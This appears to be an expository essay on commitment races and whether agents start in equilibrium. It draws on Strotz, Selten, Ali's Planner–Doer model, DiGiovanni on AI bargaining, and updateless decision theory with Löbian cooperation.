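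Suppose an agent gives weight λ(*t*) to a pleasure *t* units of time away. In her best plan, the marginal utility of consumption (the value of a little more of it) rises over time at the same proportional rate as the weight falls. At time 0, the proportional rate of change of the weight on date *t* is λ′(*t*)/λ(*t*). When she reconsiders at time τ, it is λ′(*t* − τ)/λ(*t* − τ). Her new plan agrees with the original for every τ only if this rate is constant, so the only discounting that keeps her to her plan is exponential, with λ(*t*) = *k*ᵗ for some constant *k*.

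Strotz described two strategies for everyone else. One is precommitment, which people sometimes pay for. Strotz took his annual salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant giving up some interest on the money. The other is consistent planning, in which a person rejects any plan she knows she won't carry out and picks the best of those that remain. Each choice is then the best available given what she will do later, which is already close to an equilibrium among her successive selves. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". In 1973 Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari made the game explicit by treating each decision period as a separate player and solving for Nash equilibria.

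Game theorists had another reason to split a player up, which was to examine each of the player's choices by itself. In *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, Selten (1975) wanted a stricter test than subgame perfection for choices in parts of a game that play never reaches. The usual normal form of a game lists only each player's complete plans, and Selten pointed out that this isn't enough to tell whether an equilibrium is subgame perfect. He instead used an "agent normal form", which assigns each of a player's decision points to a separate agent.

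Selten's agents share the payoffs of the player they represent, whereas Strotz's selves disagree about what is best. But shared payoffs don't remove the problem of equilibrium selection. If improving a plan requires changing two decisions together, neither agent gains by changing its own decision alone, so the inferior plan is still an equilibrium.

### Why the agent cannot begin there

Demski objects that a learning agent can't start in equilibrium, even if an equilibrium among its decision points exists. Its first decision could be a best response only if it already knew how its environment turns actions into rewards and how it will choose later, but it learns both by acting.

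Demski describes the mistake as confusing selection with control, a distinction from the earlier essay *Selection vs Control*. A selection process, such as the search method simulated annealing, tries many options, gets a score for each, and outputs one. Poor options tried along the way do no harm, because only the final output matters. A control process, such as the guidance of a heat-seeking missile, gets a single run, and every turn the missile makes affects where it can go next.

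Control doesn't require that early choices change later options. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown odds, and no pull alters the odds of any machine. Demski still counts this as control, because the gambler actually wins or loses on each pull, including those he makes only to test a machine.

An analyst who solves for an equilibrium among all of an agent's decisions selects it from the possible lists of choices. She can write down a complete list, correct any choice that isn't a best response to the rest, and repeat until nothing needs correcting. Mistakes in her early drafts have no consequences, but the agent can't go back and correct its first decision after learning something at its hundredth.

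An agent might still do some of the analyst's work in advance. A chess program chooses each real move by searching through many imagined ones, and an agent could likewise search for an equilibrium among its own decisions before making any of them. But *Selection vs Control* points out that a search inside a model is only as good as the model. An agent whose model was good enough to find the right equilibrium from the start would have little left to learn, so the objection is strongest for agents that start out knowing least.

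Demski is unsure exactly how to distinguish selection from control. The best candidate is whether every outcome matters or only the last one, but natural selection doesn't fit, since it is plainly a selection process yet never produces a final result. Selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. Even then, the objection would still stand, because it requires only that the analyst's calculation differ from the agent's single run.

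Instead of equilibrium from the start, Demski tentatively suggests that there should be some *n* after which every decision is in approximate equilibrium with the others, taking the decisions before *n* as given. Learning doesn't guarantee such a point. Bayesian learners, for example, may reach equilibrium late or never.

### A chain that starts with the wrong choice

Taking the early decisions as given can make a large difference. Suppose an agent chooses A or B at each step. It earns 2 for repeating A, 3 for repeating B, and 0 for switching. The first choice earns 0 either way. The agent is absolutely myopic, so it considers only the current step's reward.

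After an A, the agent gets a reward of 2 for choosing A again and 0 for choosing B, so it repeats A forever, and after a B it likewise repeats B forever. Both chains are equilibria, but the B chain gives 1 more reward per step from the second step onward. An agent that knows nothing about the rewards and happens to begin with A stays in the worse chain. Its first choice works like an unintended commitment, and its later decisions adapt to that choice much as a driver swerves when the other driver has locked the steering wheel.

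If one payoff changes, so that the first choice earns 1 for B and still 0 for A, an informed agent would begin with B, and always choosing A is no longer an equilibrium from the start. Always choosing A still meets Demski's substitute condition, because every decision after the first is a best response given that the first was A. This weaker condition allows more outcomes, and the agent's choice before it knew anything determines which one it gets.

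A more far-sighted agent could escape, because switching to B loses 2 once but gains 1 at every later step, compared with staying at A. An agent that gave equal weight to the current reward and the next three would expect 9 from switching and 8 from staying. An exponential discounter would switch if *c* were above 2/3. In either case, the agent would need to know that repeating B earns 3. If it tries B once and goes straight back to A, it earns 0 twice and learns only that switching gives a low immediate reward.

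### Learning to predict oneself

Economists who study self-control usually assume either that people foresee their future lapses perfectly, which they call sophistication, or that people expect none. Ariel Rubinstein objected in 2005 that a sophisticated agent would have to be "super-rational", anticipating all his future selves and arriving at an equilibrium between them. Ali (2011), in *Learning Self-Control*, examined whether a person could become sophisticated through experience.

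In Ali's model, two systems share control of one person. A far-sighted Planner decides each day how far to restrict the options, and an impulsive Doer then chooses from the options that remain. The Planner doesn't know how strongly temptation affects the Doer, and can find out only by watching what the Doer chooses when unrestricted.

A numerical example that fits Ali's simplest case shows how learning can fail. Suppose exercise is worth 0.75 to the Planner, and the effort it takes varies randomly between 0 and 1 from day to day. The Planner can make exercise compulsory, for an average net benefit of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, or leave the choice to the Doer, who sees the day's effort before deciding. A reliable Doer exercises whenever the effort is below 0.75, as the Planner would want, while a weak Doer exercises only when it is below 0.25. Leaving the choice open gives the Planner an average net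 benefit of about 0.28 with a reliable Doer and 0.16 with a weak one. If the Planner thinks only about today, he leaves it open as long as he is at least 75% sure that the Doer is reliable.

Say he begins 80% sure, and sees whether the Doer exercises but not how hard it would have been. A single missed day lowers his confidence to 57%, so he makes exercise compulsory. He then learns nothing more about the Doer, so his confidence stays at 57% and he never lifts the rule.

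Yet even a reliable Doer skips one day in four, when exercise really isn't worth the effort. Each day of exercise triples the odds that the Doer is reliable and each missed day divides them by three, so the Planner imposes the rule as soon as missed days outnumber days of exercise. A reliable Doer therefore has a one in three chance (¼ ÷ ¾) of ever having the rule imposed.

A Planner who cares about the future will experiment for longer, since what he learns can improve many later choices. Ali proved that he may still give up on a reliable Doer unless he is perfectly patient, although the expected loss shrinks to zero as his patience approaches that limit. If he instead trusts a weak Doer, he keeps seeing missed days until he changes his mind. So in the long run, people in this model may bind themselves too much but not too little, provided they know or eventually learn how hard exercise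 is for them. If they never learn this, they can mistake a weak will for a run of hard days and stay too lenient forever.

The Planner gets trapped because his only options are no rule and a rule that leaves the Doer no freedom. Suppose he can instead put down a deposit of 0.375 each day and get 0.5 back if the Doer exercises. With this incentive, a weak Doer exercises whenever the cost is below 0.75, as the Planner wants, and over time the repayments match the deposits. A reliable Doer with the same incentive would exercise every day. The Planner can therefore tell the two apart while using the arrangement that suits a weak Doer.

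Ali's general condition for full learning is called full commitment distinguishability. It concerns pairs of Doers in which a fully informed Planner would leave the first no choice and the second some choice. For every such pair, with negligible exceptions, some available commitment must remove all choice from the first Doer but not from the second. The Planner can then restrict the Doers who need it and still notice if he is dealing with one who doesn't.

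When the condition holds, the Planner eventually does as well as if he had known the Doer's type from the start. This is true however impatient he is and whatever his initial beliefs, provided they rule out no type. When the condition fails, in the main cases that Ali analyses, some initial beliefs always exist from which he may never learn enough. Saving with illiquid assets, which are hard to turn into cash, meets the condition. Locking money away sets a minimum level of saving, and a person who sometimes saves more than the minimum learns that she has more self-control than she feared. In that setting, experience can justify the usual assumption of sophistication.

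Ali's Doer is easier to learn about than a strategic player would be, because it has a fixed tendency and doesn't try to influence what the Planner believes. Ali avoided the full game between successive selves because that game has many solutions even if every self anticipates the others perfectly, and because a self that is unsure of its own willpower has a motive to behave well to impress later selves. The positive results therefore don't show that decision points would learn to reach an equilibrium if they responded to one another strategically.

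A Planner who permanently restricts a reliable Doer is in a self-confirming equilibrium. His choices are optimal given his beliefs, and nothing he observes contradicts those beliefs, though they may be wrong about moves he doesn't try. Ali found that learning leads only to some of these equilibria, because a Planner who starts out thinking every type is possible never becomes certain of something false. But he can remain too doubtful to run the test that would correct him. A far-sighted agent is in the same position if it keeps choosing A because it has never seen what repeating B would earn.

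## Why commitment races undermine equilibrium from the start

Ali's Planner can stay wrong about a reliable Doer because testing the Doer looks too expensive. In a commitment race, an agent may avoid information even when it is free, because others would demand more from it if they knew it had looked. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, an essay on bargaining between advanced AI systems, argues that this incentive makes it doubtful that such systems would play a Nash equilibrium. Combined with the arguments of Kokotajlo and Demski, it gives a case against assuming equilibrium from the start:

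1. There is reason to expect equilibrium only if the players have correct beliefs about one another.
2. Players get such beliefs by observing one another or by reasoning about one another.
3. An agent that acts on such beliefs is later in logical time than the decisions they concern.
4. Being later can cost an agent bargaining power.
5. Some agents will therefore commit before they have correct beliefs, and nothing then ensures that their commitments are best responses to one another.

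### What players need to know

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) starts by observing that if every player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows which strategies the others have chosen, then the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, because each player is choosing a best response to the others' actual strategies. She doesn't need to know that the others are rational or what they know about her.

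Players who choose at the same time rarely know one another's choices, so the main results concern conjectures, the probabilities a player assigns to the others' possible actions. If each of two players knows the payoffs, knows the other's conjecture, and knows that the other is rational, then their conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose the second driver thinks the first might lock her wheel. He knows she is rational and knows what she expects of him, so locking must be a best response to what she expects. The same is true of every action that either driver thinks the other might take.

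With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger also had to assume a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures. For two players, their conditions are weaker than Tan and Werlang's because nothing has to be common knowledge. But even these require each driver to know exactly what the other expects her to do, and strangers are unlikely to know that.

The conditions are sufficient for equilibrium play but not necessary, because players who know almost nothing can still reach an equilibrium by accident. When players lack correct beliefs, however, an analyst needs some other reason to expect equilibrium play.

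Rationality alone does not ensure that players start in equilibrium. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out which strategies remain if players know the payoffs and have common knowledge that everyone is rational. These strategies are called rationalizable. Each is a best response to some belief about what the other player will do. Every action that this belief treats as possible must also be a best response to some belief the other player could hold, and so on without end.

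Rationalizability rules out no outcome in Chicken. One driver can justify going straight by expecting the other to swerve. He might swerve because he expects her to go straight, which she might do because she expects him to swerve, and this reasoning can repeat indefinitely. He can justify going straight in the same way. If both go straight, they crash, so a crash is rationalizable even though it is not an equilibrium.

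Trouble can arise even when a game has only one equilibrium. In one of Bernheim's examples, each player has four strategies, and in the only equilibrium both play their second, for a payoff of 3 each. Yet the first and third strategies of both players are also rationalizable, because they justify one another in a cycle. If the players stick to those and are equally good at outguessing each other, they average 3.5, so both would rather avoid the equilibrium.

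### Two optimal choices and a crash

In the race described earlier, each driver either locks her wheel or waits to see whether the other has locked. Suppose each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will lock. By her own estimate:

- locking earns 1 − 11 × 0.05 = 0.45
- waiting earns −0.1 − 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.145

So she locks. He makes the same calculation and locks too, and they crash for certain, losing 10 each. Both drivers chose optimally *ex ante*, given what they believed at the time, but their choices were disastrous *ex post*.

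Their beliefs may have been reasonable. Perhaps she thought it 95% likely that he expected her to lock, which would have made waiting his best choice. He may have thought the same about her. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem requires each player to know what the other believes, and both were wrong about this. If she had known that he thought she was only 5% likely to lock, she would have known that he was going to lock, and she would have waited.

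Fairly small changes in belief alter the outcome. Locking is the better choice only if the other driver's chance of locking is below about 10.9%. A driver who puts it at 15% expects −0.65 from locking and −0.235 from waiting, so she waits. If she meets a driver who puts it at 5%, he locks and she waits, and they reach an equilibrium of the race by accident. If half of a large population holds each belief and drivers meet at random, both drivers lock in a quarter of encounters, compared with about 1.2% in the mixed equilibrium.

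### Where correct beliefs could come from

Economists often defend equilibrium by assuming that some adjustment process outside the model moves people toward it. Bernheim objected that a game contains no such process, since each player chooses once, without knowing what the others have chosen. In Bernheim's view, repeating the game doesn't help. If the players know they will meet again, the whole series of meetings is one larger game, and each player still has to choose a strategy for it without knowing the others'.

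The same reply applies to an analyst who adds the race to the game as an extra stage and solves the larger game for an equilibrium, as the calculation of the 10.9% figure did. That calculation assumes the drivers already have correct beliefs about how often others lock, so the problem of how they acquire those beliefs moves one stage earlier.

If the players can't observe one another, they might reason their way to correct beliefs, as Nash's first interpretation supposed. Pearce objected that the basic principles of rationality don't guarantee that a player's opponent has only one rational choice. If the opponent has several, the player may best-respond to one the opponent didn't make. Pearce was especially interested in situations without precedent, such as nuclear war between superpowers, where players also have no tradition to rely on.

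Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, reached a similar view while examining an assumption he called mutual predictability. A player deciding what to do assumes that her opponent will have foreseen whatever she concludes. This assumption makes sense if rationality singles out one strategy for her. But the correct theory of rationality might allow several, and then an opponent could know her situation, that she is rational, and the whole theory, and still not know what she will do.

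Players might also get correct beliefs from a shared background, without studying each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) notes that history, evolution or culture might explain such beliefs, particularly in games of coordination. Bernheim illustrated the limits of this explanation with Schelling's puzzle of two people who must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Locals tend to choose Grand Central Station and tourists the Empire State Building. If a local has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, neither place is the obvious choice. Kokotajlo's two AIs are in much the same position because they have different standards of fairness.

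### The loop in logical time

The claim that correct beliefs make an agent later does not fit well with beliefs based on shared background. If both drivers follow a rule that the car on the left gives way, each knows what the other will do, but neither decision depends on the other. Both depend on the earlier rule. So the claim holds only for beliefs an agent gets by finding out or working out what the other agent will do. Those are the beliefs that matter when strangers have no rule in common.

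Two agents that try to predict each other in this way are competing to be later in logical time. Demski points out that Nash equilibrium in effect lets both of them win. In the equilibrium where the first driver goes straight and the second swerves, each driver's choice is a best response to the other's. If each driver chooses for that reason, each decides after the other in logical time, so their decisions form a loop.

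Demski leaves open whether this is a mistake. Accurate prediction may really allow such loops, or it may not, in which case the models of traditional game theory have a flaw. Two agents can predict each other fairly well by studying how similar agents act in similar situations. But a prediction made without running the other agent's whole calculation can always be wrong, so the agent that thinks longer adds some information that the earlier prediction lacked. In practice, then, the loop may be only approximate.

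In some games, players cannot fully predict each other. Gibbard imagined two robots, Amma and Akua, playing a Ghanaian jumping game in which each lands on one foot. Amma wins if they land on the same foot, and Akua wins if they don't. The robots cannot randomise, and each can read the other's program. If Amma could predict Akua's foot in time, she would match it, and if Akua could predict Amma's, she would avoid it. They can't both succeed, so at least one must fail to predict the other despite having complete access to her program.

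In Chicken, two drivers can predict each other without contradiction. If both foresee that the first will go straight and the second will swerve, both are right and neither wants to change. The opposite forecast would also be right, however, so their ability to predict each other does not settle which outcome to expect. One driver can settle it by committing to an action without waiting to learn the other's, leaving the other to respond. If both commit this way, neither responds to the other, and their actions are compatible only by luck.

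### When looking costs more than it gains

Information about the other driver is not harmful in itself. Suppose the first driver can check whether the second has locked before she decides whether to lock, and that he has a 5% chance of locking whether or not she checks. If he has locked, she waits and earns −1; otherwise she locks and earns +1. Her expected payoff is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, twice the 0.45 she expects from locking without looking.

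Checking hurts her only if it affects what he does. If he learns or guesses that she checks before acting, he knows that she will give way to a lock, so he has more reason to lock. Let *r* be the probability that he locks against a driver who checks. Her expected payoff from checking is (1 − *r*) − *r* = 1 − 2*r*, which is below 0.45 when *r* is above 27.5%. If he always locks against drivers who check, she always gets −1.

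DiGiovanni bases the case against equilibrium on an incentive of this kind. The setting comes from DiGiovanni's earlier post, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, dispute a resource, and each bargains through a program that takes the other's program into account. Their commitments can therefore be conditional, so neither has to choose between a rigid demand and surrender. DiGiovanni also supposes that they can make these commitments fully credible and overcome problems of private information. Given these advantages, it is puzzling that they would ever make incompatible demands. They have three apparent ways to avoid doing so, but each can fail.

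Suppose Alice has registered her program on a trusted server. Bob could read it and choose his own program to fit. But Alice can foresee this, and she has an incentive to add a clause that raises her demand if Bob reads the server before committing himself. If he looked, he probably did so to adapt, which makes him more likely to concede. If she can't write such a clause, she can watch the server and commit to a high demand as soon as he opens the file. Bob must therefore choose between looking, which avoids conflict but probably gets him a worse deal, and committing blindly, which risks conflict but gets him a better deal if Alice goes along. His choice depends on his values, his tolerance for risk, and how well he expects to do in a conflict.

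Bob could choose his program without looking but have it back down if the demands clash. For example, it might demand 60 units out of 100 and settle for 40 if Alice's demand is incompatible with 60. But Alice's program can demand 60 from any program that has such a fallback, even if it would otherwise have demanded 40. Bob then gets 40, whereas he would have got 60 without the fallback. If he expects this and is willing to risk a clash, he leaves the fallback out.

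**Relying on a shared decision procedure.** Some decision theories tell an agent to take into account that a sufficiently similar agent will choose as it does, even if the two never communicate. If Alice and Bob were similar enough, each could make a fair demand and be confident that the other would too. But following the same decision theory isn't enough to make them that similar. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) notes that two agents with the same theory may still model the problem differently, notice different evidence, or approximate ideal reasoning in different ways. Competition won't necessarily make them alike either. How well a bargaining method works depends on the methods other agents use, so agents with different histories may learn different methods. They may also have to bargain before they are capable enough to have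 converged on one.

DiGiovanni claims that none of these methods guarantees compatible demands, not that conflict is inevitable or that risking it is rational. The first two methods fail only if Alice can detect that Bob is being accommodating and Bob thinks she is likely to exploit it. The last fails for a reason that would apply even if neither wanted to exploit the other.

The argument also doesn't say that Bob should act as if he moved first. Gibbard showed why that is a mistake when players choose at the same time. If two drivers both reason that way, they crash. A driver may reasonably think, "If I am going to go straight, he expects me to," because she believes he can work out what is rational for her. It doesn't follow that if she *were* to go straight, he *would* expect it and swerve. Gibbard compared this to someone who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by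 stating the correct total. He is good at arithmetic, so he can be confident that whatever total he arrives at is correct, but he can't make himself richer by deciding that the total is $130.

DiGiovanni makes a related complaint about explanations based only on the idea that an agent "doesn't want to be exploited" or wants to be first in logical time. These explanations leave out what the agent expects to happen if it looks, and why it expects that.

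### Could their beliefs be good enough?

DiGiovanni considers three reasons for thinking that advanced AI systems would have accurate enough beliefs to reach equilibrium anyway.

One objection is that rational agents should be well calibrated. Alice can study Bob's past behaviour, and Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that, under certain conditions, players who learn in this way come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni replies that Alice's belief about Bob's strategy in this encounter is what matters, and his record may not determine it. Bob made his earlier choices using beliefs about others that he has since revised. The stakes may also have been lower then, and some authority may have been able to restrain both sides. Alice has to extrapolate, and reasonable agents could do so in different ways.

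*Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* recounts an older argument for the same conclusion. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey observed that no standard of Bayesian rationality determines how a player should assign probabilities to other players' choices. Players should use all their evidence, but it is an empirical question whether their opponents are rational and what those opponents want and believe.

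This reply is most convincing for rare, high-stakes encounters between unfamiliar agents. Where similar encounters are common, a rough forecast may be enough, since a driver needs to know only whether the other's chance of locking is above or below 10.9%. But a shared forecast can become false once drivers act on it. If they learn that half of them lock, they will all wait next time, and if they then learn that nobody locks, they will all lock. Only a population-wide forecast of 10.9% can stay true, and at that rate each driver is indifferent between locking and waiting, so nobody has a reason to keep the rate there.

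Rational agents might also predict one another by introspection, because they reason alike. DiGiovanni finds it more realistic that rational agents fall into several clusters, with introspection accurate only within a cluster. Chicken poses a further difficulty, even for identical drivers. Suppose a driver is sure that the other will do whatever she does. If she treats her choice as settling his, she compares −10 for both locking with −0.1 for both waiting, and waits. Both waiting avoids most of the danger, but it isn't an equilibrium, since either driver would gain by locking alone. If she instead takes his choice as given, she can't settle on a prediction. Expecting him to lock makes her want to wait, so she expects him to wait too, which makes her want to lock. Similarity may therefore help the drivers avoid a crash, but it doesn't lead them to an equilibrium in which only one driver locks.

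Finally, DiGiovanni doubts that equilibrium models fit the evidence, since people routinely depart from equilibrium even in games far simpler than a contest between conditional programs. Huck and colleagues' experiments with rival firms support this claim. But the bargainers in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiments departed from the theory by settling on nearly equal shares, so departures from equilibrium need not lead to conflict. DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be the exception, because more agents will accept a fair demand, but thinks that AI systems could have values or beliefs extreme enough to make aggressive demands seem worth the risk.

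A more flexible concept, Bayesian Nash equilibrium, lets players be uncertain about one another's private information, such as how much each would lose in a conflict. DiGiovanni considers it an improvement but not a solution. It still assumes that each player best-responds to the rules the others use to choose actions based on their information, and Alice is uncertain about those rules.

DiGiovanni would instead model each agent as an individual making a decision under uncertainty, and ask which beliefs about the others are plausible and why. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker expressed the underlying idea in 1996 when he described other agents' acts as "just facts about an uncertain world". This approach makes less precise predictions than equilibrium analysis. For the two drivers, it can predict a crash, a single leader or no commitment, depending on what each believes, so narrowing the prediction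 requires evidence about those beliefs.

### Where the argument does not apply

In some games, players don't need to know each other's plans to reach equilibrium. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without conditional commitments, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two rational players start in equilibrium. In other games, players can rule out strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the other does, then any that become worse once those are gone, and so on until each player has one strategy left. In such games, common knowledge of rationality is enough to justify assuming equilibrium from the start, provided that the players treat their choices as independent. Chicken is not such a game, because neither driver can rule out swerving or driving straight.

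Agents with the same interests have no reason to remain ignorant of each other's choices, though they can still fail to coordinate, even in a game as simple as van Damme and Hurkens's example. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ann is sure that Bob will choose the worse option and Bob is sure that Ann will choose the better one. Each matches the choice they expect, so they end up with different options. But either would gladly see the other's choice before choosing, because they could then match it. DiGiovanni similarly distinguishes problems of collective action, where agents agree on the outcome they want and conditional commitments can secure it, from problems of bargaining, where they want different outcomes.

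Directly opposed interests don't produce a race to commit either. Amma and Akua each want to choose second, because whoever chooses first lets the other see her choice and exploit it. But the robot example shows that they can't both predict each other. It's still doubtful that they start in equilibrium, though because they can't get the information they want rather than because they avoid it.

If agents can easily reverse their choices, early mistakes matter less. Two drivers who have both locked their steering wheels could notice the danger and unlock them in time. Drivers are also less tempted to lock the wheel if they can't bind themselves by doing so. The agents may still start out of equilibrium, but they can adjust as they learn.

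Some information also can't hurt the agent that gets it. If the second driver can neither observe nor predict whether the first driver checks his wheel, her checking doesn't change his behaviour, so she should check. An agent can also safely learn facts unrelated to the other side's commitments, such as the size of the resource in dispute, as long as learning them doesn't make it look more likely to concede. Even news of a commitment can be harmless. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice has offered to join an arrangement that would reduce the damage from a failed negotiation, and Bob hasn't yet seen the offer. DiGiovanni is unconvinced that Bob should commit to ignoring every such offer in order to move first, unless there is a specific reason to think that responding would leave him worse off.

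## Choosing a policy before thinking it through

Before he hears anything from Alice, Bob could choose a rule for responding to whatever he might learn, and then keep to it, instead of deciding offer by offer which of her messages to ignore. Updateless decision theory, or UDT, applies this method to every choice. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its prior (the probabilities it started with), even after it has learned more. It has in effect made all its commitments at the outset, so it does well in a race against agents that adapt, but much less well against another agent like itself.

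### From actions to policies

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) proposed the theory and applied it to a puzzle called Counterfactual Mugging. An agent has $100, and a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, paying gains it nothing, so an agent that updates on what it sees refuses. By the probabilities before the toss, however, a policy of paying leaves the agent with ½ × 0 + ½ × 10,100 = $5,050 on average, compared with $100 for a policy of refusing. Paying is worthwhile even if Omega is imperfect, as long as it raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

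UDT 1.0, the original version, considers one observation at a time. When the agent sees heads, it uses its prior to estimate how good things would be if its program responded to heads by paying, and how good if it responded by refusing. This can fail when the best response to one observation depends on the response to another. In a puzzle that Dai recounts in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, a collection of old mailing-list posts, Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy picks A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if they pick differently. Copy 1 considers only how to respond to the number 1, and it has no reason to prefer either answer unless it knows how its program responds to the number 2. Both copies may well pick A.

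UDT 1.1 compares complete policies instead. This puzzle has four, and the two that assign different letters to the two numbers earn $10. Both copies run the same program from the same prior, so they choose the same policy and earn the $10. Selten's agents, who represent a single player, can get stuck with an inferior plan because neither gains by changing alone. UDT 1.1 avoids this by choosing for all the agents at once.

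### Thinking as a kind of updating

Neither version allows for the time an agent needs to work out which policy is best. Dai imagined two updateless agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma, one with vastly more computing time than the other. While working out the consequences of its options, the agent with more time is likely to simulate the other and discover what it will do, learning as much as it would by observing the choice. It then treats that choice as fixed and defects.

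Any theory that tells agents not to update faces this difficulty. An agent that has never calculated the trillionth digit of pi may reasonably think it equally likely to be odd or even. Calculating the digit changes the agent's probabilities just as seeing a coin land would. Uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent already knows is called logical uncertainty, and any agent that thinks for longer is updating its beliefs about such facts.

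In UDT 2, which Dai proposed in 2011, an agent chooses both a program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent with less time could become a program that cooperates only if both agents turn into that same program before a deadline. The other agent could work this out and would then do best to turn into that program too. Dai never settled how to make the idea precise, and later expressed dissatisfaction with it.

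Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, described a related method with an exact definition. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that works like a prediction market for mathematical statements and whose probabilities improve the longer it runs. An agent with time for *n* steps of thinking proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the inductor for a much shorter time *f*(*n*), such as the logarithm of *n*.
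2. It uses these early beliefs to choose a policy, which is a program for turning later beliefs into an action.
3. It runs the inductor for the full *n* steps and does what the policy prescribes.

Suppose this agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has less computing power than it does. An agent that thought before choosing could simulate the predictor, learn whether the closed box was full, and take both boxes either way. The predictor would expect this and leave the box empty. But if the agent fixes its policy early enough that the predictor can follow the whole decision, its best policy is to take only the closed box, and the predictor fills it.

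The method depends heavily on *f*, because the agent has to choose after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns the facts it would do better not to react to. Demski had no principle for finding that moment and called the method "just a dirty trick". The favourable results also hold only in the limit, as *n* grows. At short times, logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of an agent's beliefs. An agent could choose a policy of thinking longer before deciding anything important, but it will do so only if its early beliefs reflect how unreliable they are.

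### Two updateless drivers

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski argued that updateless decision theory (UDT) breaks down when there is more than one updateless agent. It works very well against an opponent who adapts. In Chicken, an updateless driver adopts the policy of going straight whatever the other driver does. If the other driver can find out her policy, he swerves, just as he would if she had locked her wheel, because her policy comes before his decision in logical time.

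When both drivers are updateless, each has to fix a policy without responding to the other's. Demski compares this to a group trying to coordinate by writing their decisions on slips of paper without seeing what the others write. Other agents may also have to choose simultaneously, but they can draw on their experience of how people behave. An updateless agent evaluates its policies by a prior it held before it had that experience.

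Each agent wants to commit to a policy before the other does, but also to understand how the other would respond to every policy it might adopt. Demski describes the result as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". To be early, an agent has to decide quickly and in a way simple enough for others to predict. That leaves it less time to think, even though it has more options to consider. Choosing a policy is harder than choosing an action, and choosing how to respond to other agents' policies is harder still.

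The method that coordinates two copies of one agent doesn't help here, because it relies on their having the same prior. Demski makes the point with the veil of ignorance, the idea in moral philosophy that people could agree on fair rules by setting aside what they know about their own position. Separate agents can't make sure that they are behind the same veil. People's beliefs are often similar enough for a common prior to be a fair approximation, because they have spent a long time learning about the same world. If they set aside everything they have learned, they also lose the reason to expect their priors to match.

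### Imagined rounds

Two updateless agents can reach an agreement only if each can predict the other. Most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium assume that they play the game repeatedly, in reality or in their heads, and learn from the results. Demski objects that such players are no longer playing a one-shot game. A player can also use the imagined rounds to influence what the other learns. For example, a driver in a game of Chicken could go straight in every imagined round, accepting the imagined crashes, until the other driver learns to swerve.

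By the folk theorem, almost any pattern of play can then be an equilibrium among patient players, as long as it gives each player more, on average, than the other could limit her to. Each player therefore has something to lose if the other punishes her for deviating.

Some of these equilibria are terrible. In Chicken, a driver can punish the other most by going straight every time, which leaves her with −1 per round if she always swerves. Suppose the two drivers swerve together for ten rounds, crash in the eleventh, and repeat. Each averages −10/11, or about −0.91, per round. If either departs from the pattern, the other goes straight in every later round. A driver who swerved when a crash was due would gain 9 once but then lose about 0.09 per round forever, so a patient enough driver goes straight and crashes. The threat is credible because the driver who carries it out gets +1 each time.

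Imagined repetition can also make cooperation possible where a one-shot game would rule it out, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the players then have to reach one of the good equilibria, and the theorem doesn't show how.

Demski finds the same structure in agents that appear not to learn at all. FairBot is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate, although each seems to need the other to cooperate first. This follows from Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement. Researchers have used such "Löbian handshakes" to model how updateless agents might come to cooperate.

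One way to calculate what these programs do resembles a repeated game. In each round, a statement counts as provable if it was true in every earlier round. The first round has no earlier rounds, so every statement counts as provable and FairBot cooperates. It keeps cooperating until its opponent defects, then defects in every later round, a strategy known as Grim Trigger. Two FairBots never defect, so the calculation settles on mutual cooperation. Against a program that always defects, FairBot cooperates only in the first round, and the calculation settles on mutual defection.

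Demski presents this as an intuition, not a proof, and isn't confident that repeated play is a good analogy for reasoning. If the analogy holds, a simple learning process is one of the best available models of an agreement between updateless agents. An agent might still be updateless about its observations while updating on what it works out by reasoning. Demski thinks this is more sensible than being updateless about everything, but is uncomfortable treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently.

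### Acting, reacting and choosing how to react

*Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, gives a more formal picture of the contest to choose a decision procedure. It arranges strategies in levels according to what each takes into account. From level 2 upward, a strategy's input is an opponent's strategy one level below it, and its output is a strategy for its own player two levels below it. The numbers in the table are for Chicken, counting only strategies that don't randomise.

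| Level | What the strategy does | Number in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Chooses an action | 2 |
| **1** | Reacts to the other player's action | 4 |
| **2** | Sees how the other player reacts, then chooses an action | 16 |
| **3** | Sees how the other player chooses actions in view of one's reactions, then chooses how to react | About 4.3 billion |

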